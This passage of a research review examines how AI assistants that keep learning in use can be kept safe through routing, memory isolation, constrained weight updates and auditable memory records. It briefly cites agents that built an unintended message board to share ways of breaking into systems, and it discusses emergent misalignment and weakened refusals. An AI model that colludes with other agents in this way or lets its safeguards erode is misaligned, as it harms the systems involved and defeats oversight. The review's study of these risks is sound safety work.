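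Good scores are hard to get because a model's stated confidence often matches its accuracy poorly. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a warning. It can detect when a model is making things up, but presumably not when it makes the same mistake every time.

Abbas and colleagues list ways a system can abstain without refusing the request, including asking for a missing detail, fetching another source, calling a stronger model and handing the case to a person. They also want the system to be able to escalate after it has drafted an answer, because a request can look easy until the evidence conflicts.

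They also recommend separating writing from the authority to act. An assistant could draft a message about a refund while a separate check determines whether the refund is issued. I find this more reassuring than a better router, because the check applies to every refund, including those the router misclassified as routine questions.

Human review has limits too. If the router in the example also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 ordinary requests, reviewers receive 680 cases a day, of which 190 are high-stakes. At five minutes each, that is about 57 hours of work, or seven full-time staff. Most of the cases will be harmless, so reviewers may stop reading carefully, and their review would then give little protection. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that people, including experts, rely too much on automated suggestions.

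### Separate stores for separate work

In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) at Meta test a router that controls which memory an agent reads from and writes to. They divide the agent's experience into clusters, each with its own store and a short description of the tasks it is meant for. Before each task, a language model acting as the router reads the task and the descriptions, then picks an existing cluster or opens a new one. The agent gets information from that cluster, and afterwards the system updates only that cluster. For a new cluster, the router also picks one of five kinds of memory: a full history of past attempts, short written lessons, or one of three statistical models for numerical data. The router follows a fixed prompt, without training or access to the scores.

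The researchers mixed 301 tasks of six kinds, including code repair, database questions and poker hands, with 97 simulated conversations between a bank and its customers. They ran all 398 tasks five times with each of four models. On most tasks, a score of 0 matches the published result of an older model without memory, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | One shared history | Routed clusters | True task labels | Cost per run, shared → routed |
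|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.030 | 0.213 | 0.284 | $200 → $61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.168 | 0.464 | 0.478 | $456 → $126 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.312 | $709 → $223 |
| Opus 5 | 0.169 | 0.401 | 0.408 | $914 → $317 |

Routing cut the cost by 65% to 72%, mainly because the agent no longer had to read a long history full of unrelated work. Routing still cost 1.4 to 2 times as much as having no memory. For the column of true task labels, the researchers told the system each task's type and fixed the assignments in advance. This is the closest the experiment comes to perfect assignment, but the researchers warn that it is not an upper limit because they did not optimise the assignments.

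Most of the improvement came from keeping histories apart, which alone added 0.117 to 0.241 to the score, while the choice among kinds of memory added 0.002 to 0.076. But when the memory held only short written lessons, keeping histories in separate clusters brought no consistent gain and raised costs by 8% to 29%, perhaps because that system already retrieved only the lessons from the most similar past task.

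The router chose both the same memory and the same grouping as the researchers in 79% of cases. With Gemini, it merged three poker opponents into one cluster in three of the five runs. With Opus 4.7, it once split the 97 bank conversations into 86 clusters. Merging is probably the worse mistake for safety because it lets a bad lesson spread, while splitting mostly limits where useful lessons are applied.

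Philip and colleagues measured only performance and cost, so any safety benefit is inferred from the design. Isolation should limit how many requests a bad lesson affects. If the support assistant served ten equally busy products from ten clusters, the note about outages would reach 1,000 requests a day instead of 10,000. Staff would have a tenth of the memory to search, and they could delete one cluster without changing the others.

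But isolation would not help customers of the product that had the outage. It also would not prevent the weakened refusals that Zhao and colleagues found, because their agents misused lessons that the system had retrieved as relevant.

Clusters also don't control access, because the router relies on descriptions and might put one customer's request in a cluster that holds another's data. Philip and colleagues say that deployed systems need authorisation for each user and task, and isolation across security boundaries. Ordinary software should enforce those rules so that a routing mistake can't override them. Philip and colleagues also advise testing what agents can do together. They cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents built an unintended message board and used it to share ways of breaking into systems.

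### Misrouting at Anthropic and OpenAI

A router can fail for weeks even if it learns nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in how the company distributed requests among its servers. On 5 August 2025, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a much longer context window, and the quality of the answers fell. The fault initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

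About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect many users. If a steady 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one error. Some users were affected much more severely because the routing was "sticky", meaning later messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other faults overlapped with it and made the reports harder to interpret, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. An operator of any router should do the same, since testing each model separately can't reveal that requests are going to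 the wrong one.

OpenAI brought a learned router to far more people when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit, so a serious question could get a weaker model because of the user's quota. Users complained about the quality of answers at launch, and Fortune (2025) reports that many blamed the router, though that doesn't establish the cause.

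OpenAI soon gave the router a safety role. In September 2025, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's stated reason was that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing the system message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He was responding to strong reactions from users, some of whom wanted the model they had chosen. The Decoder noted that the scope had grown from acute distress to "sensitive or emotional topics", and that users learned of a switch only if they asked.

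OpenAI kept changing its routing rules. TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations* quotes the company as saying that sensitive parts of conversations would now go to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 the company stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models. Testing GPT-5's models in August would have given little indication of which one a person in distress would reach a few months later.

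Some serious requests should go to a weaker model because the answer could be misused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that send flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to an attacker. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that coding-tool requests flagged for cybersecurity risk may go to the older GPT-5.2, and that legitimate security work can trigger the same switch. A router therefore has to distinguish people who need the best available answer from people who should not get it, even though both may ask about the same thing.

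### Should the router itself learn?

OpenAI trains the GPT-5 router continuously on when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often answers are correct, so the router can keep up as models and requests change. This training also carries the risk seen in the refund experiments. If users switch away from a stricter model because they dislike it, the router may learn to send them there less often, even when that model is the safer choice. I don't know of evidence that this has happened in ChatGPT, but the training signal would reward it unless OpenAI treats sensitive conversations separately.

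A learning router also sees only how its chosen path turned out, not how the others would have done. *Agentic Router* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a system that picks commands for network equipment (the "router" in the title is a network device). A language model proposes five commands, a predictor estimates what each would do, and the system runs the one with the best balance of usefulness and risk. If that command fails, the system may try the others in turn to gather more feedback. Over 140 rounds of interaction, the share of first choices that succeeded rose. But a support assistant can't try a second refund decision on a real customer to gather feedback.

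Chen and colleagues kept the part that scores risk frozen while the predictor learned. This precaution is sensible but partial, because the frozen part scores the predictor's description of what a command will do. If the predictor learns to describe a dangerous command as harmless, the risk score falls.

Freezing the whole router lets staff test it once on a fixed set of high-stakes requests. If the assistant's behaviour later changes, they can rule out a change to the router as the cause. The Meta experiment suggests that the loss in performance can be small, since with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 the fixed router came within 0.014 of the score achieved with true task labels.

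A frozen router's decisions can still change if its inputs include stored state. In Meta's system, the list of clusters grows as the agent works. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic's safety checks read everything the model reads, including memory and files, so an old note can cause a switch to another model. Router tests therefore need realistic memories as well as realistic requests.

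A frozen router also goes out of date, which matters given the results on unfamiliar categories. I would prefer to split the job between two routers. The first, a fixed gate, would decide which requests need a person, a stronger model or a ban on writing to memory. The second could then learn which of the permitted components gives the best answers. Staff would update the gate only as a new release, after checking which requests in the fixed set had changed route. In the support assistant, the nightly update could still learn that questions about "sync errors" usually concern the backup product, but only staff could change the rule that sends a day-45 refund to a supervisor.

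## How can a weight update be kept from changing everything else?

A router can stop some requests from causing updates, but the support assistant still trains its adapters on the lessons that get through. An adapter uses the same weights for every answer it helps produce, so a lesson about outages can change how the assistant handles invoices. Researchers have tried to prevent this by penalising change, by confining it to a separate set of weights, and by steering chosen knowledge into a part of the network they can later remove.

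### How a model can write lessons into its weights

Fine-tuning a model on its stored notes is the obvious method, but it can teach the model surprisingly little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a passage and then asked it questions without showing it the passage. It got 33.5% right, compared with 32.7% before the fine-tuning.

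Their method, SEAL, trains the model to write better training material for itself:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in this test is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. The software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on this material.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score becomes the reward for the self-edit.
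4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the self-edits with the best scores, so that it writes more like them.

The researchers ran two rounds. In each, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and they tried every self-edit three times. Each round's 750 trial updates took about six hours on two high-end processors.

| Training material | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
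|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With statements by the same model before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With statements by the model after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Much of the benefit comes from the form of the material. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, accuracy reached 49.4%, higher than SEAL achieved with lists of implications. Two rounds of SEAL with the rewriting prompt raised it to 55.6%.

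In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to vary the examples and how fast to train on them, then trained and answered. After SEAL, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, against 20% before. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve.

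The puzzle experiment uses test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights for a single input before answering. If the system then restores the old weights, the state S is the same as before and no update has taken place. Drift becomes a risk when the system keeps the new weights.

Zweiger and colleagues gave a model eight passages in succession, made a lasting weight update after each, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL's reward does not discourage this forgetting, because it covers only the current passage. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures each proposed edit and rejects or scales down those that would cause too much forgetting.

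A self-edit also spreads a lesson by design. Given the note that refunds settle complaints about outages, the assistant might infer that it should offer a refund to anyone who mentions an outage, and then train on that too. The reward in SEAL would not detect the mistake, since it measures how well the model absorbed the passage, on the assumption that the passage is true.

Another approach builds fast and slow learning into the network. In Google's Nested Learning (2025), some blocks of weights change often and others rarely, so that new learning disturbs older knowledge less. The slow blocks still change, so a system that learns for long enough will need some other protection for them.

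### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, makes it costly to change the weights that earlier tasks depend on. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information matrix and estimates how sensitive the model's answers on the old task are to that weight. Suppose λ is 1 and training moves two weights by 0.2 each. If F is 10 for one of them, the penalty is 0.2. If F is 0.1 for the other, the penalty is only 0.002. Training therefore tends to store the new lesson in weights that mattered little before.

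The penalty discourages change but does not forbid it, so a strong enough reward on the new task can outweigh it. The importance estimate F also reflects only the examples used to compute it. If the old-task sample contains no dangerous requests, the weights that produce refusals may look unimportant.

Replay, which McClelland and colleagues used, is simpler. It mixes old examples with new ones and works well, but *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* notes that the amount of material to rehearse grows with the model's experience. Modern models also go through several rounds of training, and it is hard to choose a mixture that preserves the results of each. The firm with the support assistant also has none of the original training data, because it bought its language model from a supplier. It could write its own examples of requests to refuse and refunds to reject, and add some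 to every nightly batch, but these would protect only the behaviour that staff had thought to include.

### Limiting divergence from the old model

A developer can also penalise changes in the model's answers, whatever happens to the weights. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the old model's probabilities p₀ and the new model's probabilities p:

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀(y | x) log[p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)]

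where the sum runs over all possible answers y to a request x. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as answers that the old model often gave become unlikely. The developer averages it over a sample of requests, multiplies by a chosen strength and adds the result to the training error. Developers already do this when they train models on people's preferences.

A limit on KL divergence also limits the total variation distance d, which bounds how much the share of unsafe answers can rise. With natural logarithms, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

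d ≤ √(KL/2)

To guarantee that unsafe answers rise by no more than 2 percentage points, the developer would have to keep the average divergence below 0.0008. Raising the probability of one answer from 10% to 90% produces a divergence of at least 1.76. Such a strict guarantee is therefore realistic only for requests on which the model should learn nothing, such as dangerous ones. It also holds only for the mix of requests the developer measured.

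A looser use of the same measure may still be worthwhile. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets about everything else. This helps because operators always have data from the new task but rarely have a list of everything the model could do before.

Researchers trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. Some versions learned to imitate supplied answers (supervised fine-tuning), while others earned rewards for correct answers of their own (reinforcement learning). The researchers then tested all the versions on six unrelated benchmarks. Those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation forgot a substantial amount in reaching the same skill on the new task.

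To find out why, the researchers built a toy problem in which a small network classifies handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting a number. For an even digit, any even number is correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever correct answers the network already tends to give, while imitation pulls it towards the supplied labels, even if they are far from its usual answers. Forgetting depended on how far the network's answers had to move. When the researchers supplied the correct labels closest to the old network's answers, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

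In the toy problem, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on the size of the weight change, including one that weighted each change by its Fisher information, as EWC does, accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The two results are not directly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and *Retaining by Doing* estimated divergence from only 100 examples. Still, low divergence is a good sign for an operator, but not proof that the model has forgotten little.

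It is also unclear how far the finding extends to safety. Shenfeld and colleagues tested general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, but not refusals. Absolute-Zero's safety declined as it trained by reinforcement learning on its own coding problems, so the method that caused the least forgetting in these experiments can still weaken refusals.

### Confining change to adapters and experts

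A rank-16 LoRA adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W has 131,072 trained weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. But the product of the adapter's two thin matrices has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can change every weight in W. The low rank restricts the pattern of these changes but not their size, which helps explain why models trained with adapters can still forget so much.

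Adapters confine a lesson better when each one is active only for certain requests. If the router never selects the support assistant's backup-product adapter for questions about the invoicing product, that adapter cannot affect those answers, though it can still affect any answer about the backup product.

Expert modules apply the same idea inside the network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets organisations train experts separately on their own private data, each alongside the same fixed public model. The developers then combine the experts into one model, and an owner who withdraws its data can have its expert removed without retraining the rest. This suggests that a deployed system could use one expert for each source of lessons. Removing an expert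 also removes anything useful it learned, so the operator has to decide in advance which lessons belong together.

### Updating a few slots at a time

Sparse memory finetuning makes the separate parts much smaller. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta used a model with a "memory layer", a pool of a million slots that replaces one ordinary layer. Despite the name, the slots are part of the trained weights, and people can't read them. Each slot has a key, which the model uses to find it, and a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer does four separate lookups. Each lookup compares a query with the keys and picks the 32 best matches, and the layer combines the values of those matches.

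Even updating only the slots that a new fact activates causes forgetting, since some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* therefore borrows TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most typical of a document. For each slot i, the score is

[c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the new material activates the slot, |B| is the number of batches of background text, and n(i) is how many of those batches activate it. Suppose there are 1,000 background batches. A slot that receives 1% of the new material's activations but appears in every background batch scores 0.01 × log(1,001/1,001) = 0. A slot that receives 0.5% and appears in 9 background batches scores about 0.023. Training changes the values of the top-scoring slots and leaves every other weight in the model fixed.

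The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, updating 500 slots (one in 2,000) at each step. They then tested it on a separate set of general questions.

| Method | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others and forgot less. Part of the difference in forgetting came from the training algorithm. Lin and colleagues used the algorithm that worked best for each method, which was a simple one for the sparse method and the more elaborate AdamW for the others. When all the methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin.

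Forgetting became significantly worse when the trivia questions themselves were used as the background text, because the formula no longer identified slots that the model needed for other things. An operator who wanted to preserve a model's refusals of dangerous requests would presumably have to include such requests in the background text. The experiments tested general abilities, so they do not show whether this would work.

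The original method also requires a model built with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes this requirement by adding such layers to an existing model. It also tests a second rule for choosing slots, based on KL divergence, which preserved more old knowledge when the new lesson was weak. Both papers focus mainly on factual questions, which a searchable document store already handles well. The next section discusses whether such lessons should be stored in the weights at all.

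### Steering knowledge into a removable part

The methods above control where a lesson goes when the developer already knows what the lesson is. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024 for cases where some of the relevant examples have no label. A gradient is the set of adjustments to the weights that training computes from an example. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that examples of a chosen kind mostly change one reserved part of the network.

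Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, in work connected with Anthropic. They wanted a model without knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of dangerous weapons. In each block of a 254-million-parameter network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other units. They then trained the network from scratch on Wikipedia, with a different rule for each group of articles:

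| Articles | What the software does | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Blocks adjustments to the ordinary part | Reserved part only |
| A tenth of the rest | Switches off the reserved part | Ordinary part only |
| All others | Trains normally | Both parts |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The network can work without them because training under the middle rule prepared it to.

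The method also worked for much of the unlabelled material, because once the reserved part had started to specialise, unlabelled examples on the same subject mostly changed that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as if it had read 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

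Removing biology was fairly cheap. The remaining model was slightly worse on general subjects, by about as much as if the researchers had trained an ordinary model with 5% less computing power. The researchers then tried to teach biology back to the model:

| How the model lost its biology | Training steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
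| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

By this measure, cutting out the reserved part worked as well as leaving the subject and its neighbours out of training. RMU seems to have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. A user could still paste the missing facts into a prompt, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge. They also used models far smaller than commercial ones, and measured how well the models predicted biology text, not whether the models could help someone do anything dangerous.

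The method would need some changes for a system that learns in use, because Shilov and colleagues applied it while training a model from scratch and knew which subject they wanted to remove. The support firm would have to reserve part of the network for lessons from customers and keep it separate through hundreds of nightly updates. A habit such as granting refunds too readily may also be harder to isolate than a subject with its own vocabulary.

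### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

Most of these protections assume that a model whose weights change little, or in few places, will behave much as before. GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model has already shown that this assumption can be wrong. If a model gives refusal a probability of 51% and compliance 49%, and always picks the likelier option, an update that moves 2 percentage points from refusal to compliance will make it always comply where it used to always refuse.

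The clearest example comes from rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible kind. For the 4,096 by 4,096 table, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model judged the answers. The share of harmful answers jumped soon after training began.

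Rao and colleagues also ran a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests and found no strong effect. The model had begun to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to harmful ones stayed largely the same, so an operator who tested only refusals would have missed the problem.

This result shows that an update can do broad damage with very few trained numbers. The weights may still have moved far, because the researchers multiplied the adapter's output by 256. Shenfeld and colleagues provide better evidence on how far weights move when a model forgets. They found that forgetting sometimes followed small movements, and that large movements sometimes caused none.

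Counts of changed weights can also be misleading. Other researchers had observed that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision number format that rounds away small adjustments. When they repeated the training with a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer confined to a few weights.

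The evidence on repair is just as fragile, because a superficial property of the data can easily make a repair look successful. When Rao and colleagues trained their misaligned model on safe financial advice, it seemed to recover after only 40 examples and become hard to misalign again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They studied one model and mainly one kind of advice, so their broader claim that emergent misalignment is less robust than people think needs more support.

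### Does safety have its own part of the weights?

Protecting a model would be much easier if its safe behaviour depended on a separate set of weights. A developer could freeze those weights and train the rest.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a subspace specific to safety and did not find one. A subspace is a set of directions in which the weights, or the network's internal signals, can change. The directions that strongly affected safety also strongly affected usefulness, and amplifying them increased both helpful and harmful behaviour. Harmful and harmless prompts also activated overlapping parts of the network.

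Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal signals controls whether it refuses. Researchers have also found similar directions for emergent misalignment in models trained on different data. These findings seem to conflict with the work above, but refusals may also depend on things outside that direction. To refuse a dangerous request, a model first has to recognise the danger, and it probably uses much of its general knowledge to do so. Training that changes this knowledge could weaken refusals without changing the direction.

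Rao and colleagues also found that sudden turns in the direction of an adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tested for linear separation, so a more complicated division might still exist, but developers don't yet have a dependable set of safety weights to freeze.

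### What SafeAdapt proves

A limit on the weights can still guarantee safe behaviour if it is derived from that behaviour. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for small agents that move around a grid.

The method starts with an agent that is safe on an old task, and a rule that identifies every unsafe action in every situation. On a frozen lake, for example, it is unsafe to step towards a hole. The software lists all the situations in which at least one action is unsafe. It then calculates as wide a range as possible for each of the agent's weights, such that any combination of values within the ranges still leads to a safe choice in every listed situation. The agent can then learn a new task by any gradient-based method. After each training step, the software moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

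To check a whole region of weights at once, the software calculates a lower bound on the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. If a situation has m safe actions, this total must exceed m/(m + 1). With two safe actions, for example, it must exceed two thirds, so at least one safe action has a probability above one third, while the unsafe actions together have less than one third. The agent's most probable action must therefore be safe.

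The theorem says that the agent will choose a safe action in every listed situation of the old task, at every point during the new training. It rests on four assumptions:

- There is a finite number of separate situations and actions.
- Every situation has at least one safe action.
- The original agent already passes the safety threshold everywhere.
- The agent always takes the action with the highest probability.

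Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with EWC and with unprotected training on a four-by-four grid representing a lake. The new task had holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Risky situations handled safely, old task | Episodes without an unsafe step, old task | Success on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
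| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

EWC acted correctly in 94% of the risky situations but still failed in 40% of episodes, because one wrong step into a hole is enough to fail an episode. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old task and did slightly worse on the new one. The guarantee does not cover dangers that exist only in the new task, and the permitted region may not contain an agent that can do the new task well.

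Almost every assumption fails for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, so nobody can list the risky ones. No simple rule identifies the unsafe answers either, because whether a sentence is harmful depends on its context. Language models often pick randomly among likely words instead of always choosing the most likely one. None of the models in the experiments described earlier was perfectly safe to begin with.

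Network size is also a problem. The calculation tracks the lowest and highest values that each signal in the network could take, and these estimates become looser with every layer. In a deep network, the permitted ranges could become so narrow that the model learns almost nothing. Anisimov and colleagues list larger networks and continuous situations as open problems.

The method might suit a small component beside the language model. The support firm could train a separate network to approve a refund, reject it or pass it to a supervisor, using only the product and the number of days since purchase. With ten products and 365 possible day counts, the firm would have to check 3,650 situations. Ordinary code could enforce a 30-day limit just as well, so the certificate would be worthwhile only where the forbidden choices are easy to list but the network has to learn the good ones.

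## How should a system store what it has learned so that people can inspect and correct it?

The support assistant learns workarounds, customers' preferences and exceptions to rules, and staff can't check most of these as exhaustively as they could check a small refund network. The firm can store each lesson outside the model's weights as a memory record, which the assistant can retrieve for later requests. How much control this gives the firm depends on what else the record contains and who may change it.

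### The life of a memory record

In the refund example, the assistant stored a single claim, that refunds settle complaints about outages. The note left out everything that would have helped staff see the mistake. A fuller record of the same event might look like this:

| Field | Sample record | What it lets an operator do |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A supervisor approved a refund on day 45 because the customer lost work in the outage of 3 March | Read the lesson and compare it with policy |
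| Source | Conversation 58213; the supervisor's decision; text drafted by the assistant | Check what happened and find other records from the same conversation |
| Time | Decision on 12 March, record written that night | List the records that are older than a policy change |
| Scope | Backup product, cases already with a supervisor | Keep the record out of other conversations |
| Confidence | One case, confirmed by a supervisor | Hold back lessons with little support |
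| Expiry | 11 April, unless staff renew it | Let an exception lapse even if everyone has forgotten it |
| Parent records | Record 1988, which describes the outage | Recheck this record if 1988 turns out to be wrong |

The record starts as a proposed lesson, which a language model drafts after the conversation. The model can easily turn one exception into a general rule at this stage, so the draft should go into a holding area that can't be accessed during live conversations. Software can reject drafts that have no source or that contain payment details, and a person can read the ones about refunds. The confidence field should be based on evidence, such as the number of separate confirmed cases, rather than the model's stated confidence.

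Once a draft passes, the software saves it to the memory with an identifier and a version number. The software usually finds records for later requests by similarity search. It turns each record and request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the records closest to the request. A scope filter should run before the search, so that a question about invoices is never compared with the backup product's records. The model then receives the retrieved records along with the request. If the software logs which records it supplied, staff can later list every conversation that a bad record could have influenced.

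Suppose the firm then extends the refund period to 60 days for customers hit by an outage. Staff write a new version of the record and close the old one, which stays available to investigators. Expiry also stops retrieval but keeps the text. Deletion removes the text, which the firm may have to do if a customer asks. It does not remove other records that the assistant derived from this one, so staff need the parent field to trace them when something has gone wrong.

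Abbas and colleagues similarly want operators to treat an agent's memory as a governed data store, with rules for writing, retrieval, provenance, retention and deletion, and to test it against attacks.

### How the main designs differ

Few published memory systems keep all these fields, because their designers mostly wanted to improve performance. MemGPT (Packer et al., 2023), for example, was designed to work around the limited size of the context window. It treats the window like a computer's working memory and outside storage like a disk, and the model issues commands to move text between them. Staff can read the stored text, but one page may mix many lessons from different sources.

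Mem0 (2025) stores short facts, which are easier to review than pages. A language model extracts them from a conversation, compares them with similar facts already in the store, and decides whether to add, change or delete anything. When two facts conflict, the model still decides which to keep. A time-stamped graph reduces the risk of losing the correct fact by keeping both. It stores a fact as a link between two things, such as a customer and a product, with the dates when the link began and ended. When the customer changes products, the software closes the old link and adds a new one, so staff can still see what the system had on file at an earlier date. This works well for facts that change, but less well for advice such as "ask what the customer lost before discussing a refund".

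*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores advice drawn from an agent's past tasks. A language model judges whether the agent succeeded at a task, and the system then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each record has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the memory raised the success rate of three models by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points, and the agents needed fewer steps. Operators can read the records easily but will find them hard to check, because they have no fields for source, scope or expiry. The system also adds records without removing any. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the system may save the error as a recommended strategy.

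How a system edits its memory can matter as much as what it stores. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps. In an existing method, a language model rewrote the whole memory after each task. By step 60, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

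To prevent this, their own system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate items. Each item has an identifier and two counters that record how often it helped and how often it did harm. One model does the tasks and marks which items were useful, a second extracts lessons from the results, and a third drafts small additions or corrections. Ordinary software merges these into the playbook, so no model rewrites the whole text. This also makes review easier, because staff can read the night's changes line by line, as programmers do with code. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ACE beat the methods they compared it with by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

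### Does a memory make an agent learn?

An agent with a memory can score well simply because its model is good. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with the memory wiped before every problem. If r₁ is the average score with memory, r₀ the average without it, and r_max the highest possible score, then

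gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

The problems come in six series, from sales forecasting to poker, and in each series the model can discover something it could not have known beforehand. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory searches. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

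The table shows results for two of the models. "Plain history" means the agent keeps its entire past conversation in the context window. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex also keep one long conversation but shorten it when it grows too large. With the notepad, the model rewrites its own notes as it works.

| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
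| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
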